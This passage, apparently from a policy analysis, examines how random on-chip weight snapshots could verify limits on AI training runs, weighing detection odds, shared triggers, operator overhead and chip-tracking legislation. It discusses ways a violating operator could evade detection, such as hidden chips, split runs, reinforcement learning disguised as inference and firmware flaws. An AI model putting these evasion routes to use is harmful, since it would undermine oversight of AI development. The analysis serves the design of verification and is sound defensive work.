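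Using more chips for a shorter time doesn't help the operator either. The number of chip-days stays the same, so the expected number of snapshots does too, but they are spread over more chips. At f = 0.1, a run on 49,000 chips for 30 days leaves evidence on about 46,600 of them, while the same run on 98,000 chips for 15 days leaves it on about 76,100. Some chips in the longer run hold several snapshots, but an inspector needs only one. Shavit proves that with independent snapshots, spreading a run over more chips never lowers the chance of detection.

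### When the chips share a trigger

Both results hold only if each chip's snapshots are timed independently of the other chips'. Pausing all the chips together on one signal avoids nearly all the waiting in a synchronous cluster, but it removes this independence. A run that takes place between two signals then appears in no chip's snapshots, so its chance of escaping detection is exp(−f × T), regardless of the number of chips.

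At f = 0.1, a 30-day run has a 5% chance of escaping detection, while a one-day run has a 90% chance. Using more chips now helps the operator because it shortens the run. The table shows this effect for a run of 1.47 million chip-days, on Shavit's assumption that the operator can divide the work perfectly.

| Length of run | Chips needed | Escapes at f = 0.1 | Escapes at f = 1 | Escapes at f = 7 |
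|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 49,000 | 5% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 10 days | 147,000 | 37% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 3 days | 490,000 | 74% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 1 day | 1.47 million | 90% | 37% | 0.09% |

A shared trigger differs most from independent snapshots in short runs. Suppose an operator uses all of its 100,000 chips for one day at f = 0.1. If each chip takes snapshots at independent random times, nearly 10% of the chips take one that day, and inspecting 24 chips gives a better than 90% chance of finding a snapshot. With a shared trigger, all the chips take a snapshot or none do, so inspecting all 100,000 would still give less than a 10% chance.

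A higher shared rate fixes this, and seven shared pauses of 1.25 seconds a day take up only about 0.01% of the cluster's time. Storage is a larger concern, because full copies would fill 70 times as much disk space as at f = 0.1 unless the operator removed duplicates or the verifier let it delete most of the copies.

Separate triggers for smaller groups would also help. Groups of 1,000 chips would keep the lost time to about 0.014%. At f = 0.1, a one-day run on 100,000 chips would then include an average of ten group snapshots, and the chance of escaping all of them would be about 0.005%. An inspector would still have to examine chips from many groups, since only about a tenth of the groups would hold a snapshot from that day.

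A server that sends the signals could guarantee a minimum number of snapshots by choosing one random moment in each four-hour period. But after that snapshot, the operator would know that no other would come until the period ended. The server would have to add snapshots at completely random times to remove that certainty.

### Gaps that no sampling rate closes

The formula assumes that a snapshot reliably records what the chip was doing. If the firmware records the wrong region of memory, sampling more often produces more copies of the same harmless data. Recording the whole memory or random blocks reduces this risk, but the verifier still has to recognise the weights.

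Inspectors can sample only the chips on their list. When Shavit wrote in 2023, hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold, many without the necessary security features, and governments might be unable to find them all. He acknowledges that such chips set a lower limit on the size of run the system can reliably detect. Exempt chips have the same effect if an operator can combine enough of them. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training could let several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out a large run together, so a verifier may have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

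A violator may also use hidden chips for only part of the work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a violator that experiments on a secret cluster and then needs a larger, monitored one to train the final model. Snapshots might expose the final training run. But running a finished model takes relatively few chips, so the paper concludes that checks on inference would give high confidence only if they covered virtually all relevant clusters.

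Several operators can also share a run. If ten companies each contribute a tenth of the chips, auditors of any one company will find a much smaller share of its chips involved. Shavit proposes sampling from all operators as if they were one. This works for the largest runs but greatly increases the number of inspections for smaller ones. For clusters that mix chips with and without working records, Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip could check the others' credentials before exchanging data with them.

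The more often inspectors miss tampering, the more chips they must inspect. If they recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, they need about twice as many inspections. No number is enough if an attack leaves no trace. One flaw can affect every chip of the same design, so testing thousands of them doesn't provide thousands of independent safeguards.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, points out that states may stop relying on mutual verification if they merely think subversion is likely enough. They could then demand full visibility into each other's workloads. As a last resort, they could switch off their chips, which would also end permitted uses, and let rival inspectors confirm the shutdown.

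### Training that consists mostly of inference

Shavit's examples are long pre-training runs, in which all the chips update one model from a fixed body of data. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts at a task, called rollouts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. Producing the rollouts is inference, and separate chips often do it. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes training chips that send each new version of the weights to a group of inference chips. The programs that score the answers run on ordinary CPUs, so an accelerator's snapshots would not record them.

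Rollouts can take up most of the training time. In its own measurements over 60 training steps, the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) found that they took 49% of the average step, and 58% when the model wrote longer reasoning. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports more than 95% when responses could be 32,000 tokens or longer.

Generating rollouts accounts for a much smaller share of training's calculations than of its time. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that, for each weight and each token, producing a rollout takes two calculations and updating the weights takes six. Some methods also compare the model with a fixed reference version, which takes another two. Generation therefore accounts for 20% of the calculations with that comparison and 25% without it. It takes so long because the chip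 must read the weights from memory again for each new token. A rule that counts calculations could miss a run that occupies many chips for weeks.

Slow generation helps a verifier that counts every snapshot, because the run takes more chip-days than it would at the full speed Shavit assumes. Chips that finish their rollouts early still hold the weights while they wait for the others. It is hard to recognise that these chips belong to a training run, because each one holds a finished model that is answering questions.

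Suppose only 5% of the chips in the 1.47-million-chip-day run update the weights, and the verifier accepts snapshots from the rest as ordinary inference. At f = 0.1, the verifier would need about 1,190 inspections a year instead of 45 to have the same chance of finding a training chip. It could avoid this increase by requiring the operator to state which run and step produced the weights in each snapshot, including snapshots from inference.

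Repeated snapshots could help to test such claims. If the chips hash only the weights, the same shard of an unchanged model gives the same hash every time. In reinforcement learning, the hash changes after each update. If a large group of chips supposedly serves one fixed model but keeps producing new hashes, the operator would need to explain why. A company that often updates its public models would also produce new hashes, though, so the verifier would still have to examine the training history.

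That history may no longer exist, because standard methods typically discard the rollouts after the update that uses them, according to *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026). An honest operator might then be unable to reproduce the weights in a snapshot. More frequent snapshots would shorten the gap between known versions of the model but would not restore the missing data, so the rules would have to require operators to keep the rollouts.

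Reinforcement learning already uses enough computing to matter. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop a set of language models, attributes about 1.4 million GPU-hours to it, or 17% of the project's computing, excluding data generation done in advance. That is about 58,000 chip-days, half as many as the Chinchilla-280B run in Shavit's table. If the verifier could read every log and recognised all the chips involved, a rate of 0.00012 snapshots per chip per day would give a 99.9% chance of recording at least one snapshot of the run. If the verifier relied on physical inspections, catching a run of that size would take roughly 1,500 inspections a year for an operator with 100,000 chips at f = 0.1. Scher and Thiergart, who concentrate on pre-training, expect that future agreements may also have to cover later training and inference.

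A separate sensor could help the verifier decide which inference chips to check. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether a power meter outside the chips can detect synchronous training hidden in declared inference. Its statistical test remains valid however often the verifier checks the readings, and it catches most disguised runs within a day. The most successful disguise was still undetected after a day about one time in seven, but it required 93% more computing to train an equally good model. If that extra work took proportionally more chip time, the run would also leave nearly twice as many snapshots.

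## What overhead operators would accept

Shavit writes that operators would comply much more readily with a 1% overhead on each dollar of training compute than with a 20% overhead. This is a judgement, and neither figure comes from data on operators. He adds that, going by the history of arms control, the strictest verification measures may make states less likely to comply.

His comparison covers the combined running costs of pausing the chips, storing the training history, and checking that history on a trusted cluster, so the pauses can't use up the whole 1%. In a 30-day run with hourly checkpoints, repeating half an hour of training to check one snapshot takes about 0.07% of the run's computing. Checking 14 snapshots would take about 1%, leaving almost nothing for pauses.

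Companies and legislators have taken public positions on a simpler measure, the US Chip Security Act, a bill that would require chipmakers to verify where their chips are. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill's requirements as untested and possibly unworkable. Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA, a member of the association, told him privately that it could comply. NVIDIA put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account. The House committee that approved the bill in March 2026 chose a light version to limit the burden on companies, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The companies and legislators addressed feasibility and burden in general, but none specified what share of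 chip time would be acceptable.

What operators already give up for other purposes is a better guide, although most of those losses buy them something.

### What confidentiality costs

NVIDIA's Confidential Computing encrypts data entering and leaving the chip, so that a cloud company can run a customer's model without being able to read it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the slowdown on a server with eight B200 chips by running the same work with the protection on and off. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which apparently sells such systems.

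| Work on B200 chips | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Inference, well configured | 1% to 3% |
| Inference, standard software | 30% to 40% |
| Training, 16-bit numbers | 10% to 12% |
| Training, 8-bit numbers | 19% |

The training figures come from measured step times. For a model with 41 billion weights, a step took 15.8 seconds with the protection and 13.95 without it. The chips calculated equally fast in both cases, and all the delay came from encrypting the data they sent each other. With 8-bit numbers, the calculations take less time but the chips exchange the same amount of data, so encryption takes up a larger share of each step.

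Losses on other systems have been higher. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that a single H100 produced 17.7% fewer tokens per second with one model and 21.1% fewer with another. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found that training steps on four chips took 8.68 times as long on average. Steps for GPT-2 XL took 41.6 times as long, which fell to 3.03 times after the researchers combined many small messages into larger ones.

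Asad and Grunseid think that most operators would give up confidentiality if it halved their throughput. If it reduced throughput by 10% to 20%, the choice would depend on the customer. A hospital or a bank may accept that much overhead because it could not otherwise use a cloud at all, and it can turn the protection off for work that doesn't need it. A weight snapshot protects nobody's data, and the operator can't turn it off. Operators would therefore probably be willing to accept less overhead for monitoring than for confidentiality.

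The monitoring may also use Confidential Computing, which Baker and colleagues include among the on-chip features a verifier could rely on. An operator that already uses it would have no extra cost. For any other operator, it could add 10% or more to the cost of training, far more than rare snapshots would add on a chip working alone. The increase might be even higher on a large cluster, because the protection blocks direct transfers between a chip's memory and the network card. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this because they used only one server.

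The encrypted link to the host is also slow, at about 10 GB/s on the B200. If an H100's encrypted link ran at that speed, copying its full memory would take 8 seconds instead of 1.25. With 100,000 chips pausing independently at f = 0.1, the run would take at least 41% longer. The protection hardly slows calculation, so hashing would take no longer than before. Copying a hashed weight shard in the background would therefore avoid most of this delay.

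### What repeatable arithmetic costs

A replay will match the original run's hash only if the two runs are identical to the last bit, but rounding varies with the order in which a chip's threads finish. *DASH* (2026) reports that identical calculations gave corrections that differed by about 0.0001 from run to run, and that software that fixes the order eliminated the differences.

Fixing the order makes some threads wait. *FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) reports that this reduces throughput by up to 38% in FlashAttention-3 and 25% in FlashAttention-4. Both are widely used programs for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. These figures cover only the calculation of corrections for attention. If that calculation took up 10% of each training step (an assumed share), the step would take up to about 6% longer with FlashAttention-3 and 3% longer with FlashAttention-4.

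This overhead may be avoidable. Achanta's own program rounds each contribution to a whole number of very small units before adding it. Whole numbers give the same total in any order, so no thread has to wait. On an H100, the program ran 5% faster than the fastest program that doesn't give repeatable results. But Achanta tested only one operation on one chip, and a full training run has other sources of variation, such as the order in which chips combine their results.

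Operators use repeatable inference mostly for debugging and verification, and *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that lost throughput may be the reason. In one of its tests, a system was answering ten requests at once when an eleventh arrived that needed a repeatable answer. All eleven then had to use slower software, and throughput fell by 56% compared with eleven ordinary requests.

Repeatable training helps engineers because they can rerun a fault and find its cause. They can switch it on for an hour and off again, whereas a verifier might need it for months. The few per cent of overhead from repeatable arithmetic therefore counts against the replay schemes that need it, and an operator's willingness to accept that overhead while debugging is weak evidence that it would accept it throughout a run.

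### What faults and slow chips cost

Epoch AI estimates that checkpoints and hardware failures together would take up about 2.1% of the time in a run on 16,384 chips. Operators accept that loss because they can't prevent every failure, and a checkpoint saves them more time than it takes. A snapshot taken for a verifier saves them no time, so their acceptance of the loss shows only that a run can remain worthwhile with a loss of this size.

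In ByteDance's records, many jobs ran at least 10% slower than they could have, so operators evidently tolerate large losses that are hard to diagnose. But when ByteDance's engineers found a cause they could remove, they removed it. Operators would know exactly which delays came from snapshots, so they would press for shorter or fewer pauses.

The overhead an operator would accept also depends on its alternative to being monitored. Baker and colleagues argue that reliable checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace blanket export bans, which would let chip companies sell more. A buyer that would otherwise get no chips might accept a 20% overhead, while a company that already has its chips, and whose competitors run theirs unmonitored, might refuse 1%.

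### What one per cent is worth

Renting an H100 cost just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and nearly $3 in August, according to the data company Silicon Data's figures in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). Long contracts can be cheaper. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* lists a five-year offer in China at 14.58 yuan per chip-hour, or about $2 at seven yuan to the dollar.

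At $3 per GPU-hour, a cluster of 100,000 H100s costs $300,000 an hour, $7.2 million a day and $2.63 billion a year. The table shows the yearly cost of several percentage losses.

| Loss | Share of time | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Shared trigger, f = 0.1, pauses of 1.25 s | 0.000145% | $3,800 |
| Independent snapshots, f = 0.1, pauses of 0.026 s | 0.3% | $7.9 million |
| Shavit's lower figure | 1% | $26 million |
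| Checkpoints and failures, at Epoch AI's rate | 2.1% | $55 million |
| Confidential training, 16-bit numbers | 10% to 12% | $260 to $310 million |
| Independent snapshots, f = 0.1, pauses of 1.25 s, no overlap | 14.5% | $380 million |
| Shavit's higher figure | 20% | $526 million |

An operator that owns its chips might calculate a lower cost. At $30,000 per chip and a working life of six years, the cluster loses $500 million in value a year, so losing 1% of its time costs $5 million, excluding electricity and buildings. But the rental price is the better measure when chips are scarce, because it is what the lost hours would have earned. By that measure, the same percentage costs more as demand rises. The B200 rented for $5.50 to $5.80 an hour in August, so losing 1% of the time on 100,000 B200s would cost about $50 million a year.

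### Losses and evidence at each sampling rate

The next table is for a run on 100,000 chips. The second column gives the chance that a given chip holds at least one snapshot after 30 days, and the others give the time lost to pauses. Where independent snapshots have a range, the higher figure assumes that no pauses overlap. The lower figure allows for overlap in a cluster organised like Meta's, with 20-second steps and 20 copies of the model.

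| Snapshots per chip per day | Chip holds a snapshot | Independent, 0.1 s | Independent, 1.25 s | Shared, 0.1 s | Shared, 1.25 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3% | **0.01%** | **0.14%** | **under 0.001%** | **under 0.001%** |
| 0.01 | 26% | **0.10% to 0.12%** | 1.3% to 1.4% | **under 0.001%** | **under 0.001%** |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.5% to 1.2% | 6.4% to 14.5% | **under 0.001%** | **under 0.001%** |
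| 1 | nearly 100% | 1.8% to 11.6% | 22% or more | **under 0.001%** | **0.0014%** |

The losses in bold stay below 1% on either assumption. Shavit's rate of 0.1 is at the edge of what a 1% limit allows if the firmware only hashes the memory, and far beyond it if every chip has to wait for a full copy. If no pauses overlap, the highest independent rate that keeps the loss to 1% is

f = 0.00864 / d

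for a pause of d seconds. That gives 0.086 snapshots a day for pauses of 0.1 seconds, which leaves evidence on 93% of the chips after 30 days. For pauses of 1.25 seconds it gives 0.007, which leaves evidence on 19%. A pause of 0.026 seconds, enough to hash only a 10 GB shard, would allow 0.33 snapshots a day, and practically every chip would hold one.

Independent snapshots can be useful even when the percentage in the second column is low. At 0.001 a day, a forbidden run on 49,000 of the chips would leave snapshots on about 1,450 of them.

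If all chips share a trigger, the same percentage is the chance that every chip holds a snapshot. At a rate of 0.001 a day, there is a 97% chance that no chip holds one. An operator could accept several shared triggers a day, if someone finds a way to deliver the signal without warning the operator.

### Costs that the percentage leaves out

Asad and Grunseid tested software for answering requests on one chip. With encryption, the standard version ran 35% to 39% slower and a modified version less than 1% slower. Most of the difference came from moving one small copying task so that it no longer held up the main program. Snapshots would probably need similar engineering work on each operator's training software, and again whenever that software changed.

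Engineering costs wouldn't shrink much for a smaller operator. Assuming 20 engineers at $500,000 a year each, the work would cost $10 million a year. That is 0.4% of the yearly cost of 100,000 chips at $3 an hour each, but 3.8% for 10,000 chips and 38% for 1,000. Shavit expects running costs to grow in proportion to an operator's computing, but engineering costs would not, unless the chipmaker or the developers of common training software did the work once for everybody.

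Removing an eight-chip server for a day to inspect it costs $576 in lost rental, at $72 per chip. Interrupting the run could cost more. If each removal stopped the whole run for five minutes (an assumed figure), the 1,920 inspections a year required at f = 0.001 would stop it for 160 hours, which is 1.8% of the cluster's time and worth $48 million. The lost time would fall to 0.2% at f = 0.01, with 206 inspections a year, and to 0.04% at f = 0.1, with 45.

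With pauses of 0.1 seconds, the rate of 0.01 would then have the lowest total overhead of these rates, about 0.3% for pauses and inspections together. The lowest rate would save about 0.1% in pauses but lose 1.6% to additional inspections. An operator could avoid most of this loss by keeping spare servers ready, or by having inspectors take all of a month's servers at once.

A single fault in the snapshot firmware would use up the whole 1% allowance for a year if it stopped the cluster for about three and a half days. The design in which a chip waits for the verifier's server to confirm each hash carries a similar risk. At f = 0.1, a snapshot occurs somewhere among the 100,000 chips every 8.6 seconds on average, so a synchronous run would soon stop if the server failed. If the server were down for 1% of the year, the operator would lose about 1% of its computing, however short the normal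 pauses were. The chip could instead store the hash and continue, with a limit on how long it may go without a confirmation.

**Leaked weights.** Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. In Shavit's design, the operator keeps the full copies of the weights, but the firmware that makes them can read everything in the chip's memory, and a flaw in it could give an attacker the same access. A 90-day run on 100,000 chips uses $648 million of computing at $3 per chip-hour. If the finished weights are worth at least that much, each additional percentage point in the chance of theft costs the operator as much as a 1% overhead on the run. A faster hash wouldn't reduce this risk, which an operator may fear more than the pauses.

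### Monitoring that operators have accepted so far

NVIDIA already offers a free service, now called Fleet Intelligence, that monitors its customers' chips. When NVIDIA announced it, the company stressed that customers would choose whether to install the software and that the software could only read data. It also said that its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. NVIDIA says the program that runs on each server has a minimal footprint, but gives no figure for the slowdown. The service checks once a day that the chip's firmware is genuine, but only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so H100 owners get the activity readings without that check.

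Participation has since become compulsory for some customers. At the end of November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require certain AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the service to show which chips they have and where they are (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). The service covers more than 100,000 chips. A seller can make monitoring a condition of sale without waiting for a law, at least while buyers have few other suppliers.

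The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Companies could comply through inspections, sworn statements or a signal from the chip. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, found the signal to be the cheapest, according to Infobae. The version the House committee approved would let the Commerce Department waive some rules if they harmed American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea.

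Location checks have met strong resistance even though they take almost no chip time. Executives quoted in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* say that compulsory tracking would discourage foreign buyers, and trade groups expect Chinese competitors to gain. They worry about losing sales, which depend on whether buyers trust the chip and whether rival chips carry the same monitoring. Weight snapshots would reveal far more than a location, so buyers are unlikely to accept them just because the overhead is low.

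Foster also plans to propose requiring operators to have a licence to run advanced chips, and requiring each chip to verify its licence before it connects. Like a snapshot that needs confirmation from a server, this check would normally add little overhead but could stop the chip if the check failed.
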